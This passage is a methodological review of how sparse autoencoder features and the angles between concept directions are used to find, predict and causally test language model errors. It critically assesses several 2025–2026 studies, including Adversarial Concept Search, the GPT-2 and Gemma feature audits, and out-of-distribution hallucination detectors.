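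The number of features can overstate the number of distinct patterns. Five features favoured OLMo 2 7B over the 13B version, but four of them have identical median differences and describe nearly the same pattern, references to illustrations in HTML files.

In some groups, the difference also shrank considerably once the researchers removed the words that didn't fit the description. In the comparison of Llama 2 7B and 13B, five of the 13 listed features then fell below both thresholds from step 3. The original group for a feature described as landscapes and people's interactions with them had passed the performance test, but the words that fitted the description failed it, with a median difference in probability of only 0.003.

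Tjuatja and Neubig tested eight of their findings on text that Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B generated. They predicted, for example, that Llama would produce more tabs and OLMo more commas. Six predictions were significant at the 0.05 level, but only three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. These tests use new text, but they measure how often each model generates a string rather than how well it predicts one.

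The features also changed when they trained the SAE from a different random start. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur between such runs. This matters less for finding failure modes than for claims about what the model represents, because a description that predicts errors on new inputs is useful whichever run produced it. But one run can't show that a failure mode is absent. Combining several runs, as Tjuatja and Neubig suggest, would find more candidates but require more tests.

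### Asking people which errors belong together

People can also help form the groups. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5 answering that Montreal is further north than London, and that a person moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both mistakes might come from associating cold places with the north, and a person can confirm that they belong together. An algorithm learns to recognise the group from such judgements. Having people judge the cases it is least certain about next can reduce the number of judgements needed.

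The experiments used online comments and Llama 3.1 8B. Existing labels took the place of a person. The groups included comments about women or Christians and comments that drew a "disagree" reaction. The table gives the best results for the "disagree" group. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier.

| Features | Classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
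| Raw activations | Linear SVM | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| SAE features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| SAE features | Linear SVM | 83.0% | 1,000 |

SAE features helped the linear classifier, but a neural network on the raw activations performed best. This would make sense if the SAE made information easier to use without adding any. The comparison is rough, though, because the raw activations came from the second-to-last layer and the SAE features from the last. The researchers also report each method's highest accuracy on the test data, which favours lucky results. These accuracies are hard to judge without knowing the size of the group, since always answering "no" would score 80% if 80% of the comments were outside it.

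People had already named the groups in this experiment, and the accuracy measures how well the classifier recognises them. It doesn't show that the method can find an unknown group, or that Llama makes more errors on the comments in these groups.

### Are SAEs better for discovery?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are especially suited to finding concepts that a researcher could not have specified beforehand, such as the qualities that make headlines popular. Detecting or reducing flattery in a model's replies, by contrast, starts from a known concept. According to Peng and colleagues, the main negative results for SAEs are that simple classifiers detected known concepts better than SAE features did, and that prompting steered models towards them better than SAEs did.

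Their main positive example is the method of Movva and colleagues, which trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects features that predict an outcome, and asks a language model to describe them. The outcomes were the popularity of headlines, the party of a speaker in Congress, and the rating in a restaurant review. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 were significantly linked to the outcome, compared with at most 24 for each of three rival methods.

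Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, provide further support. They compare two sets of texts by the share of texts in each set that activate a feature. An owner could apply this to errors and correct cases by ranking features by

P(feature fires | error) − P(feature fires | correct)

Jiang and colleagues compared replies from different language models and had another model check every reply for each proposed difference. The differences found with the SAE were larger on average than those found by prompting a language model to compare the replies, and cost between half and an eighth as much to find. In another test, they hid ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 others. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model's success varied with the order of the texts. This result is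 encouraging for finding rare failure modes. But the first test checked the differences on the same replies used to find them, so some could be due to chance, which a check on new replies would rule out.

The negative results are about known concepts, so they don't settle whether SAEs are good for discovering unknown ones. But this doesn't show that SAEs are better than other sources of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues point out that a researcher can label data for a newly found concept and test it without the SAE, so an unreliable feature need not lead to a false conclusion. This is a good reason to test every description, but it applies equally to descriptions from clusters, principal components or random directions.

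Later checks also can't recover what the SAE missed. If no feature responds to dogs in snow, the owner won't see that description among the candidates. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results on known concepts partly to the information an SAE loses in reconstruction, but the same loss can hide an unknown concept.

A better argument for learned features is that people read features one at a time, so each feature has to correspond to a recognisable concept by itself. A probe doesn't need this because it can combine many random directions into a useful one. The evidence that training makes features more recognisable is mixed. Trained features were easier to name than random directions in Shen's test, but Korznikov and colleagues found that the best of their partly random SAEs was nearly as interpretable as a fully trained one. Those tests did not measure whether the named features helped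 people find more failure modes.

The studies of discovery didn't compare SAE features with PCA or random directions either. BehaviorBox and SAEfarer didn't test any competing basis. Zhang, Wald and colleagues compared SAE features with raw activations, but only for known groups. Peng and colleagues report that the hypothesis method also beat a version that selected entries of the text embedding directly, which is evidence that the SAE itself helped. The other baselines in that comparison used topic models, word sequences or prompting. Jiang and colleagues used language models, topic models and ordinary embeddings as baselines.

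BehaviorBox shows why random directions would be a useful control. The two probabilities in each of its vectors make up most of the vector's magnitude, so even a random direction could often pick out words that one model predicts better. Such a direction might easily pass the performance threshold, and comparing it with a trained feature would then test whether its words are as coherent as the feature's.

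To compare bases fairly, a researcher could take the same number of directions from an SAE, PCA and a random dictionary, and add clusters of the raw activations. The same person or language model would describe the top inputs from each without knowing their source. The researcher would then collect new inputs for every description, measure the model's error rate on them, and count duplicate descriptions once. The test needs many descriptions, because even if 12 of 20 from the SAE and 7 of 20 from PCA matched new inputs with a high error rate, the p-value would be about 0.2. Planting some failure modes beforehand, as *Domino* did, would also show which of them each basis misses.

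## Predicting errors from the angles between concepts

Checking a description requires new inputs that fit it, and collecting them takes a lot of work when descriptions combine several concepts. For example, 1,000 facts and ten languages make 10,000 combinations, such as the capital of Spain in Korean, and someone has to translate each question before a language model can answer it. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) ranks the combinations by how likely the model is to fail on them, using only activations for the separate concepts, before anyone writes or translates the combined questions.

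The ranking depends on the angles between the concepts' directions. The method predicts that the model can combine two concepts if their directions are nearly at right angles, and predicts an error if the directions are close.

### From overlapping directions to errors

The argument starts from superposition, in which a model represents m features in d dimensions, with m larger than d. Suppose an activation is h = Az, where column a_i of A is the direction of feature i and at most k entries of z are nonzero. Theorems from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that a decoder given A can recover z exactly if k is small enough and A meets certain conditions. These conditions don't require the directions to be at right angles.

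Exact recovery requires an activation without noise. Suppose two features are active, their directions have length 1 and a cosine of c, and every dimension of h contains random noise with standard deviation σ. If a decoder estimates the two strengths by least squares, the error in each has a standard deviation of

σ/√(1 − c²)

This equals σ at a right angle, 1.25σ at c = 0.6 and 3.2σ at c = 0.95. Without noise, the error is zero at any of these angles.

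Lu and colleagues rely on a more general theorem. If the noise has a length of at most η, the error in the recovered features is at most a constant times η (the constant depends on k), with probability 1 − ε, provided that d is at least proportional to

α log²(m/ε)

Here α measures how much the features relevant to the input overlap. Each relevant direction has a sum of its absolute cosines with all the relevant directions, including itself, and α is the largest of these sums. It is 1 when the directions are all at right angles and grows as they get closer to parallel.

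The theorem gives a sufficient number of dimensions, but recovery may work with fewer. More overlap therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that errors will follow. Lu and colleagues also prove a bound for a simpler case, in which later layers read the features linearly but with slightly wrong weights. For two active features, the part of the bound that depends on overlap is proportional to √(1 + |c|), so even identical directions would raise it by only 41%.

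| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Without noise, a decoder can recover a few active features exactly, even if their directions overlap. | Theorem |
| With noise, more overlap means that the guarantee requires more dimensions. | Theorem |
| Activations in language models are noisy, or later layers read them imperfectly. | Hypothesis |
| Later layers read only the features relevant to the question. | Hypothesis |
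| Poor recovery of these features leads to wrong answers. | Hypothesis |

Lu and colleagues call this imperfect recovery lossy, and the ICML 2026 conference lists a version of the paper as *Lossy Superposition*.

### The interference score

For a combination C with n directions, the compositional interference is

CI(C) = (1/n) max_i Σ_{j≠i} |cos(a_i, a_j)|

Suppose three directions have cosines of 0.6 between the first and second, 0.1 between the first and third, and 0.2 between the second and third. The sums for the first, second and third directions are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

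The paper is inconsistent about whether to include each direction's cosine with itself, which is always 1. Including it would raise the score in the example to 1.8/3 = 0.60. This can change the ranking only if combinations have different numbers of directions. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.3 scores 0.15 without the extra term and 0.65 with it, so including the term would move the pair from below the three directions to above them.

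With only two directions, the score is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. With more than two, a researcher could instead use the largest, smallest or average cosine. Lu and colleagues tried all three, and most also predicted errors in most settings. They prefer their own score because it follows from the theorem and was the most stable. But since cruder scores also work, the results are better evidence for a general link between similar directions and errors than for this particular formula.

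### Estimating the directions

An SAE could supply the directions, but Lu and colleagues decided against it because an SAE adds assumptions and practical difficulties of its own. They estimated directions from the residual stream, using a different method for each task:

- For a word in an artificial command, such as "jump", they averaged the activations at that word over commands containing it.
- For a two-step question, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, they took the activation at the last token of each separate question. The first asks for the author of *1984* and the second for George Orwell's birth year.
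- For a fact in another language, they combined the activation for the English question with a set of orthogonal directions that capture 99% of the variance in 8,000 samples of text in that language.

As a side effect, the score in the method for other languages partly measures how evenly a fact's overlap with the language is spread across the language directions. These directions are at right angles to each other, so the score is the sum of the fact's absolute cosines with them, divided by n. The sum is 1 for a fact that lies entirely along one direction and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for a fact spread equally over four, although both facts overlap equally with the language as a whole.

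Raw activations also need a correction, because features such as the prompt's format can dominate them. Suppose the activations for one group of questions average (10, 0), and two questions in the group have activations (10, 1) and (11, 0). The cosine between these two activations is 0.995, mostly because both include the group's average. Subtracting that average leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are at right angles.

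For two-step questions, this correction changed the correlation between score and correctness from 0.178 to −0.210, so higher scores went with more errors instead of fewer. Groups of questions differed in both their typical cosines and their difficulty, which hid the pattern within each group. In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues identified the groups by looking at plots, so the result depends partly on their judgement. In later experiments with other models, they used an automatic clustering method, and the scores still predicted errors.

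### Artificial commands

The first experiments used SCAN, an artificial language in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Lu and colleagues trained small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 4% to 80% of the possible commands, then ranked test commands by interference. The table shows four of these models, with the failure rate as the baseline for PR-AUC.

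| Dimensions | Commands used in training | Failure rate | PR-AUC | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 0.297 | 0.459 | 0.151 to 0.173 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.532 | 0.572 | 0.032 to 0.048 |
| 64 | 8% | 0.043 | 0.146 | 0.082 to 0.125 |
| 32 | 16% | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

For all 11 models with a reported PR-AUC, the ranking's PR-AUC was higher than the failure rate (p < 0.001 in a permutation test). For single commands, though, the score was only weakly correlated with correctness. The strongest correlation was −0.28, or 8% of the variance.

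The intervals and p-values probably overstate the certainty. The score depends only on which concepts a command contains, so "jump left and walk twice" and "jump twice and walk left" get the same score. The tests treat such commands as independent instead of grouping them.

Longer commands contain more concepts and tend to be harder, so the score might only reflect length. Lu and colleagues compared commands with equal numbers of concepts and found that the pattern mostly remained. It was weakest for commands with two concepts, where many errors were miscounts, such as three jumps for "jump twice".

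### Two-step questions and facts in other languages

The main experiments on an existing language model used Llama 3.2 3B. Lu and colleagues kept only the two-step questions for which the model answered each part correctly on its own, so its errors couldn't come from being unable to answer one of the parts. The model still failed on 78.4% of the combined questions.

Ranking these questions by interference gave a PR-AUC of 0.873, a modest improvement on the 0.784 of a random ranking. The paper gives no permutation test or interval for this improvement. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the correlation of −0.210 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.885 between rank and accuracy after averaging the questions in bins. Averaging removes most of the variation between questions, so this figure doesn't show how well the score predicts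 a single error.

Two other models gave similar results. The PR-AUC was 0.836 for OLMo 7B, with a failure rate of 0.786, and 0.699 for Qwen2.5 14B, with a failure rate of 0.603. But for both models, the questions at the very top of the ranking were not consistently the hardest, which would matter to someone who can test only a few combinations.

For facts in other languages, Lu and colleagues ranked questions within each of ten languages, so that differences in difficulty between languages could not produce the result. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B in four of these languages.

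| Language | Failure rate | PR-AUC | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.219 | 0.419 | 0.154 to 0.235 |
| Spanish | 0.326 | 0.509 | 0.152 to 0.218 |
| Chinese | 0.587 | 0.650 | 0.040 to 0.089 |
| Korean | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.041 to 0.082 |

The gain was significant in all ten languages. With Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, it was significant in 18 of 20 cases. The exceptions were Japanese for Llama 2 and Chinese for Qwen, where the ranking did slightly worse than a random one. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may store some facts directly in Chinese, in which case the angle with the English fact would be irrelevant, but they did not test this.

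The method was less reliable for whole topics that could be failure modes, such as national capitals in Japanese. Across 20 topics per language, the correlation between interference and accuracy on held-out facts was significant in five of the ten languages, and only Ukrainian would pass a Bonferroni correction. For Japanese, the main text reports a significant correlation (p < 0.01), but the held-out results show a correlation of −0.26 (p = 0.26). The results also depended more on the choice of score. For Korean, the correlation was −0.51 with compositional interference and +0.60 with the average cosine.

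### Labels and missing controls

The method needs some combined inputs because Lu and colleagues chose the layer for each task using a validation set of 10% of the examples. This requires running the model on combined questions and checking its answers. The chosen layers were usually near the middle of the network (layer 13 of 27 for two-step questions, and typically layer 12 of 27 for other languages and layer 5 of 10 for SCAN). Someone with a new kind of combination would have to collect a labelled sample or guess the layer.

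With those labels, a researcher could also train a probe on the activations for the separate concepts. If the probe ranked the combinations better than the angles did, the angles would be missing useful information. The paper includes no such probe and no comparison with SAE features or random directions, so it can't show which basis is best for measuring interference.

A control that uses only the model's outputs would be easy to add for the two-step questions. The model has already answered both separate questions, so a researcher could rank the combinations by its confidence in those two answers. A model that answers each part correctly but with low confidence may be more likely to fail when it has to combine them.

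### Rare concepts

A model may also fail on a combination because the combination or its concepts were rare in the training data. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation on SCAN, where they could count everything the models had seen. In 11 of 13 settings, interference correlated more strongly with correctness than did either the concepts' average frequency or how often they occurred together. The correlations with frequency were also negative, so the models got commands with more common concepts wrong slightly more often, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

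They also trained 75 models with 32 dimensions on the same data, changing only the random seed. If interference reflects something specific to each model, a model's own ranking should predict its errors better than the other models' rankings do. Its own ranking was better, but only slightly. When they ordered all 75 rankings from worst to best at predicting each model's errors, the model's own came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance (p = 0.008). A model's own ranking therefore beat another model's about 55% of the time, which suggests that much of the useful signal comes from the shared task and data.

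Lu and colleagues had no training counts for the existing language models. Questions about obscure people could have both high interference and a high error rate, even if interference does not cause errors. Rough measures of fame, such as visits to a person's encyclopedia page, could help test this.

### How often and how strongly features occur together

A small angle may cause little trouble if the two features are rarely active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure called effective interference that takes this into account:

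I_ij = ρ_ij × π_ij × M_ij

ρ_ij is the cosine between the directions of features i and j, π_ij is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M_ij is the average product of their values on those inputs. Suppose M is 4 for two pairs of features. One pair has a cosine of 0.6 but is active together on only one input in 10,000, so its effective interference is 0.00024. The other has a cosine of 0.1 and is active together on 20% of inputs, which gives 0.08, more than 300 times as much. A ranking by cosine would put the first pair on top.

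In experiments with SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the overall overlap between feature directions rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Training reduced overlap mainly between features that were active together. Costa and Tolooshams also prove that, in a simplified SAE, a small training step on an input with two active features tends to move the two features' directions towards a right angle.

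The frequency term matters less for Adversarial Concept Search because a combined question contains all its concepts by definition. But how often concepts occurred together in training could still explain the results. If language models learn like these SAEs, they would separate concepts that often occur together and leave rarer pairs close. They would also have had less training on combining the rarer pairs, so a small angle could predict errors without causing them. Results from SCAN partly support this explanation, since models trained on more of the possible commands had concept directions closer to right angles. The weak correlations with co-occurrence are evidence against it, but only for SCAN.

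The other two terms point to information that compositional interference leaves out. It ignores feature strength, so a weak feature counts as much as a strong one. It also uses absolute cosines, so it doesn't distinguish features that reinforce each other from features that partly cancel. Lu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement may explain why the questions with the very highest scores weren't always the hardest for OLMo and Qwen.

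Adding strength and sign to the score might improve the ranking, but neither paper tests this. Costa and Tolooshams measured interactions between the features of an SAE, not between a language model's own concepts. They also caution that effective interference doesn't by itself imply an effect on the model's behaviour.

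## Whether a feature linked to failure causes it

A small angle between two concepts may predict errors only because the concepts rarely appeared together in the training data. Any other feature that predicts errors may also do so without causing them. Suppose one of the classifier's SAE features, labelled "snow", fires mainly on photographs in which the classifier mislabels a dog as a wolf. The owner might conclude that snow makes the classifier output "wolf" and that removing the feature would fix the errors.

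### Four claims about a feature

The owner's conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can be false even if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts errors in the data examined. | A higher error rate where the feature fires, corrected for the number of features searched | (No claim above it; the usual danger is luck.) |
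| It predicts errors on new data. | The same measurement on inputs from another source, with the feature and threshold fixed | In the first set, every photograph with snow came from one blurry camera. |
| Its label describes what it detects. | A person or model uses the label alone to predict where the feature fires, including on near misses | The feature detects any white background, which happens to be snow in both sets. |
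| Changing it changes the errors. | The error rate after editing the feature, compared with random edits of the same size | The feature does detect snow, but later layers ignore it, and the errors occur because snow hides the dogs' legs. |

Only the last claim requires the researcher to intervene on the model while it runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, and steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction:

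Ablation: h → h − z_j d_j

Steering: h → h + α d_j

Here z_j is the feature's value, d_j its direction and α a strength that the researcher chooses. If ablation makes the errors disappear, they depended on the feature. If steering causes errors on inputs that the model had classified correctly, the feature is enough to cause them. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if two features each push the classifier towards "wolf" strongly enough to cause an error, adding either one causes errors, but removing only one doesn't fix them because the other is still there.

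An edit can also affect the output without changing any answers. If the correct answer is "dog" but the logit for "wolf" is higher by 2, an edit that narrows the gap to 1.8 still leaves the answer wrong. The researcher therefore has to count both the errors an edit corrects and the errors it introduces.

### The GPT-2 audit

The sentences in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of GPT-2 small have the form "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave the keys to", where the right answer is Tom. A program built 300 of them by drawing from lists of names, places and eight objects. The SAE feature most strongly linked to failure (d = 2.93) averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and it fires almost only on sentences about keys.

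A public catalogue of SAE features labels this one as references to cryptographic keys. Based on this label, the researchers hypothesized that GPT-2 confuses ordinary keys with encryption keys and that this confusion interferes with its choice of name. They tested the hypothesis in three ways.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first ablated the feature at every token of the 45 sentences about keys. If the feature were causing the failures, accuracy on these sentences should have risen towards the 92.5% that GPT-2 achieved on the other 255. Instead it fell from 6.7% to 4.4% (from three correct answers to two). They conclude that the feature is not a sufficient cause, but ablation tests whether it is a necessary one. To test sufficiency, they would have had to add the feature to sentences about, say, a book and see whether GPT-2 began to fail.

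Second, they compared how well different sets of features predict failure.

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top SAE feature | 0.839 |
| Top 10 SAE features | 0.837 |
| Top 20 | 0.872 |
| Top 50 | 0.920 |
| Top 100 | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE features | 0.933 |
| Raw activation, 768 entries | 0.929 |

The last three results differ by less than the variation between cross-validation folds, so the SAE did not improve the prediction. The first ten features together did no better than the top one, probably because they all detect the same sentences. A rule that flags every sentence containing the word "keys" would also have an AUROC of 0.84. The top feature almost never fires on sentences without that word, so its AUROC there would be about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

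Third, they repeated the audit with the five random seeds mentioned earlier. The original feature ranked first in only one run, and three others ranked first in the rest. These four features had values of d between 2.78 and 2.93 in the original sample, so small differences between samples were enough to change their order.

The audit provides good evidence that using "the keys" instead of another object causes failures in sentences of this kind. The program drew each object at random, so comparing the sentences with and without keys is much like a randomised experiment. The failure rate was 93.3% with keys and 7.5% with other objects, and it stayed high for keys with every seed. The audit doesn't identify what goes wrong inside GPT-2.

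### What a failed ablation can miss

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi mention three possible reasons for the failed ablation. The feature may be a side effect of reading the word, several features may share the causal role, or the damage may happen in an earlier layer.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that chatbots adopt, gives two reasons why ablating one feature often has little effect. Other features may carry the same information, and the model may recover it from other tokens. In the study's preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour already known to be tied to it. Redundancy is a serious possibility for GPT-2, because the ablation left in place nine other features with a d of at least 2.66. Ablating all ten together would be a better test.

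Larger groups of features don't always have a useful effect either. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) examines 300 SAE features, chosen partly for their correlation with correctness. Ablating a single feature changed the model's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) by 0.0125 percentage points on average. Steering with the best 50 to 300 features did not improve accuracy or calibration and often made both worse. The study's own steering method improved calibration by more than 15 points, so calibration could be changed, but these SAE features were a poor way to do it.

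An intervention can also fail for a technical reason. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which a learned direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature. Steering along it pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU removed the change, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Researchers can guard against this by first running the same procedure on a feature with a known effect.

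### Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Nourbakhsh and colleagues carried out a much larger audit. They used eight multiple-choice datasets, two Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and existing SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. For each question, they recorded the margin:

m = logit of the correct answer − logit of the strongest wrong answer

The audit then had four steps:

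1. Train probes on the SAE features to predict wrong answers, low margins and uncertainty, and collect the features with the largest weights.
2. Remove features that seem to track the format or topic of a question.
3. Keep features whose directions push clearly towards the correct answer or the strongest wrong one, using a contribution score like HalluSAE's.
4. Edit the remaining features one at a time on test questions. The edits set a feature to zero, set it to its average, or raise it by one, two or four standard deviations.

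The second step matters because a feature can predict errors by detecting something incidental. For instance, if a model gets more questions wrong when the correct answer is D, a feature that detects when the correct answer is D will predict errors. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each feature depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the order of the answers, and the text's topic or length. They converted each measure to a percentile among the features tested and took the highest of the four as the feature's risk score. Features scoring above 0.80 failed the screen.

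Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this screen and the other requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets. The researchers kept the best 300, and the third step reduced these to 55. Of these, 26 still had a tag for a formatting artefact or a topic.

The table shows what happened when they edited these features and randomly chosen ones. Each strength of edit counts separately.

| Features edited | Tokens edited | Edits | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
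|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or answer options | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Random | Question or answer options | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |
| Selected | Last token of prompt | 2,500 | 0.154 | 2 | 9 |
| Random | Last token of prompt | 9,950 | 0.237 | 18 | 22 |
| Adapted HalluSAE | Last token of prompt | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

When the edits were to the question or the options, selected features corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. But the selected features also made 36 correct answers wrong, so the edits did not reduce the total number of errors.

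The advantage in corrections also shrinks when each combination of a feature and a prompt is counted only once. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations, because several strengths of edit often corrected the same answer, while the random features' eight corrections came from eight combinations. The rates are then 0.17% of all combinations for these features and 0.14% for the random ones. The direction of the effects also changed with the prompt template and the order of the answers, which makes these features unreliable for correcting errors.

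In this audit, probes predicted wrong answers better from the last token (mean AUROC 0.715) than from the options (0.662) or the question (0.569). But editing the selected features at the last token moved the margin less than editing random ones, so better prediction did not come with greater causal influence.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also ran an adapted version of HalluSAE, whose developers describe its selected features as responsible for errors. Choosing features by their contribution to the wrong answer gave a mean AUROC of 0.775, only slightly higher than the 0.761 for 100 features picked at random from the same SAEs.

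The HalluSAE probes used 711 different features, and 679 of them (95.5%) failed the artefact screen in every setting where the method selected them. Some features would fail even if no artefact mattered much, because the risk score is relative. By construction, about a fifth of features are above the 80th percentile on each of the four measures. If the measures were independent, a feature would pass all four with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%, so 59% of features would fail in a single setting. The HalluSAE result is well above this, but it doesn't mean that 95.5% of the features detect only artefacts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues caution that the score is not a probability of contamination.

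HalluSAE's features had by far the largest effect on the margin, but editing them corrected only about 0.33% of wrong answers, almost the same as the 0.35% for random features at the same token. Part of the effect on the margin may come from how often these features fire. The median HalluSAE feature was active on 58% of inputs, compared with about 0.13% for the selected and random features. The audit therefore does not support the claim that these features cause errors in a way that editing can repair. However, it is not an exact replication because it used smaller models and fixed the layers in advance instead of searching for them.

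### Directions that can repair a failure

A causal test is easier to interpret when the researcher created the failure and so knows its cause. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, by Kendiukhov, takes this approach with AION-1, a model that estimates properties of galaxies. The model's inputs include an image and a map that marks where the survey's software detected an object. When Kendiukhov shifted the map by 25 pixels and left the image unchanged, the estimated brightness of a typical galaxy fell by 79%.

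He then tried to repair the estimate by adding a vector to the activations in a middle layer. Recovery is the share of the lost brightness that this restores. The simplest vector is the difference in means, the average activation with the correct map minus the average with the shifted one. He built a vector from an SAE by combining the features that differed most between the two conditions. He scaled all the vectors to the same length.

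| Source of the vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 13.4% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference in means | 64.3% |
| PCA | 68.1% to 73.4% |

Every SAE beat the random direction, so the SAE features contained causal information. But 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference in means, which takes only a subtraction to compute. Results also varied with the random seed. Three SAEs with 2,048 features, identical except for the seed, had recoveries of 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. Two studies, one that trained only the first SAE and one that trained only the third, could have reached opposite conclusions about whether SAEs rival the difference in means.

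Reconstruction quality didn't help identify the good SAEs. The SAE that reconstructed activations best had a recovery of 53.5%. The one with the highest recovery reconstructed them worse than average, and only 10.5% of its features were alive.

The strength of the edit also matters, because with larger vectors even the random direction restored up to 48% of the brightness. Kendiukhov avoided this by choosing the strength in advance. His comparison covers only one layer of one model. He also chose the SAE features by how much their activity differed between conditions, not by their measured effects, so the SAEs might perform better with a better selection.

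### When the SAE is trained again

The seeds changed the sentences in the GPT-2 audit and the SAE in the astronomy study. An owner who wants to rely on a particular feature needs it to be stable under both kinds of change.

Large SAEs are often unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only about 30% overlap between runs for a dictionary of 131,000 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in another run fell from 91.8% for dictionaries of 512 features to 54.5% for dictionaries of 32,768. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary of 15 features had a match rate of 93.3%. These studies used different models and in some cases different matching rules, but they all suggest that small dictionaries are more stable.

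Unstable features may still describe a stable part of the activation. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No direction in the first SAE closely matches one in the second, but both pairs span the same plane. Kurochkin (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this pattern in trained SAEs. The stable features carried most of the information relevant to prediction, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. A ranking that combines many features may therefore persist after retraining even if its top feature disappears. A single feature that marks a rare word or phrase is less likely to persist.

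Features with similar directions may not have the same causal effect, as Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, showed for two image models. He matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another SAE, ablated each one separately, and compared the changes in the model's output:

error = ‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖²

A pair passed if this error, summed over all test images, was at most 0.25. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% or 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar encoder and decoder directions still failed. The test measures any change to the model's output, so a feature that passes may have no effect on the model's mistakes.

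### When the data change

A detector can also score well by recognising which type of task a response comes from, if some tasks produce more errors than others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with RAGTruth, the dataset on which Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens. RAGTruth contains answers to questions, summaries, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained unsupported claims, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

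A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712. The best version of ReDeEP, a detector that uses the model's internal computations, reached 0.746. Another version scored 0.732 overall but only 0.395 to 0.636 when each of the three tasks was measured separately. A linear probe could identify the business descriptions perfectly from the activations, so any detector trained on all three tasks could use this shortcut. The same check would be useful for RAGLens, whose AUROC of 0.841 for the same model may also partly reflect differences between tasks.

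Performance then collapsed on SQuAD, a different set of questions about short passages.

| Detector, Llama 2 7B | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe on activations | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Probe on SAE features | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA, a neural network on activations | 0.749 | 0.552 |

All three detectors performed close to chance on the new data, and using SAE features did not prevent the drop. Different labelling methods may explain part of the drop, since people labelled the RAGTruth responses and a language model labelled the SQuAD answers.

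Other detectors have transferred well. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one language model's text usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC on text from another. *HACK* (2025) reports a loss of less than 5% when the prompts changed but the questions still came from TriviaQA. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes, trained on RAGTruth, reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another dataset, HaluEval, but did less well on its dialogues and summaries.

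These results are compatible because each study changed something different. A probe may still work with a new writer or prompt but fail on a new kind of task. An owner should therefore test a detector on the particular change expected in use. The owner should also test the threshold, since a detector's scores can shift even when it ranks examples in the same order. Rathmayr and colleagues warn that their probes need a new threshold when the rate of unsupported claims changes.

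### When prediction is enough

A feature doesn't have to cause failures to help a model's owner choose which inputs to check. The GPT-2 feature is useful for this because almost every sentence on which it fires is a failure, even though ablating it repairs nothing. Conversely, HalluSAE's features strongly influenced the margin but ranked errors only slightly better than random features did.

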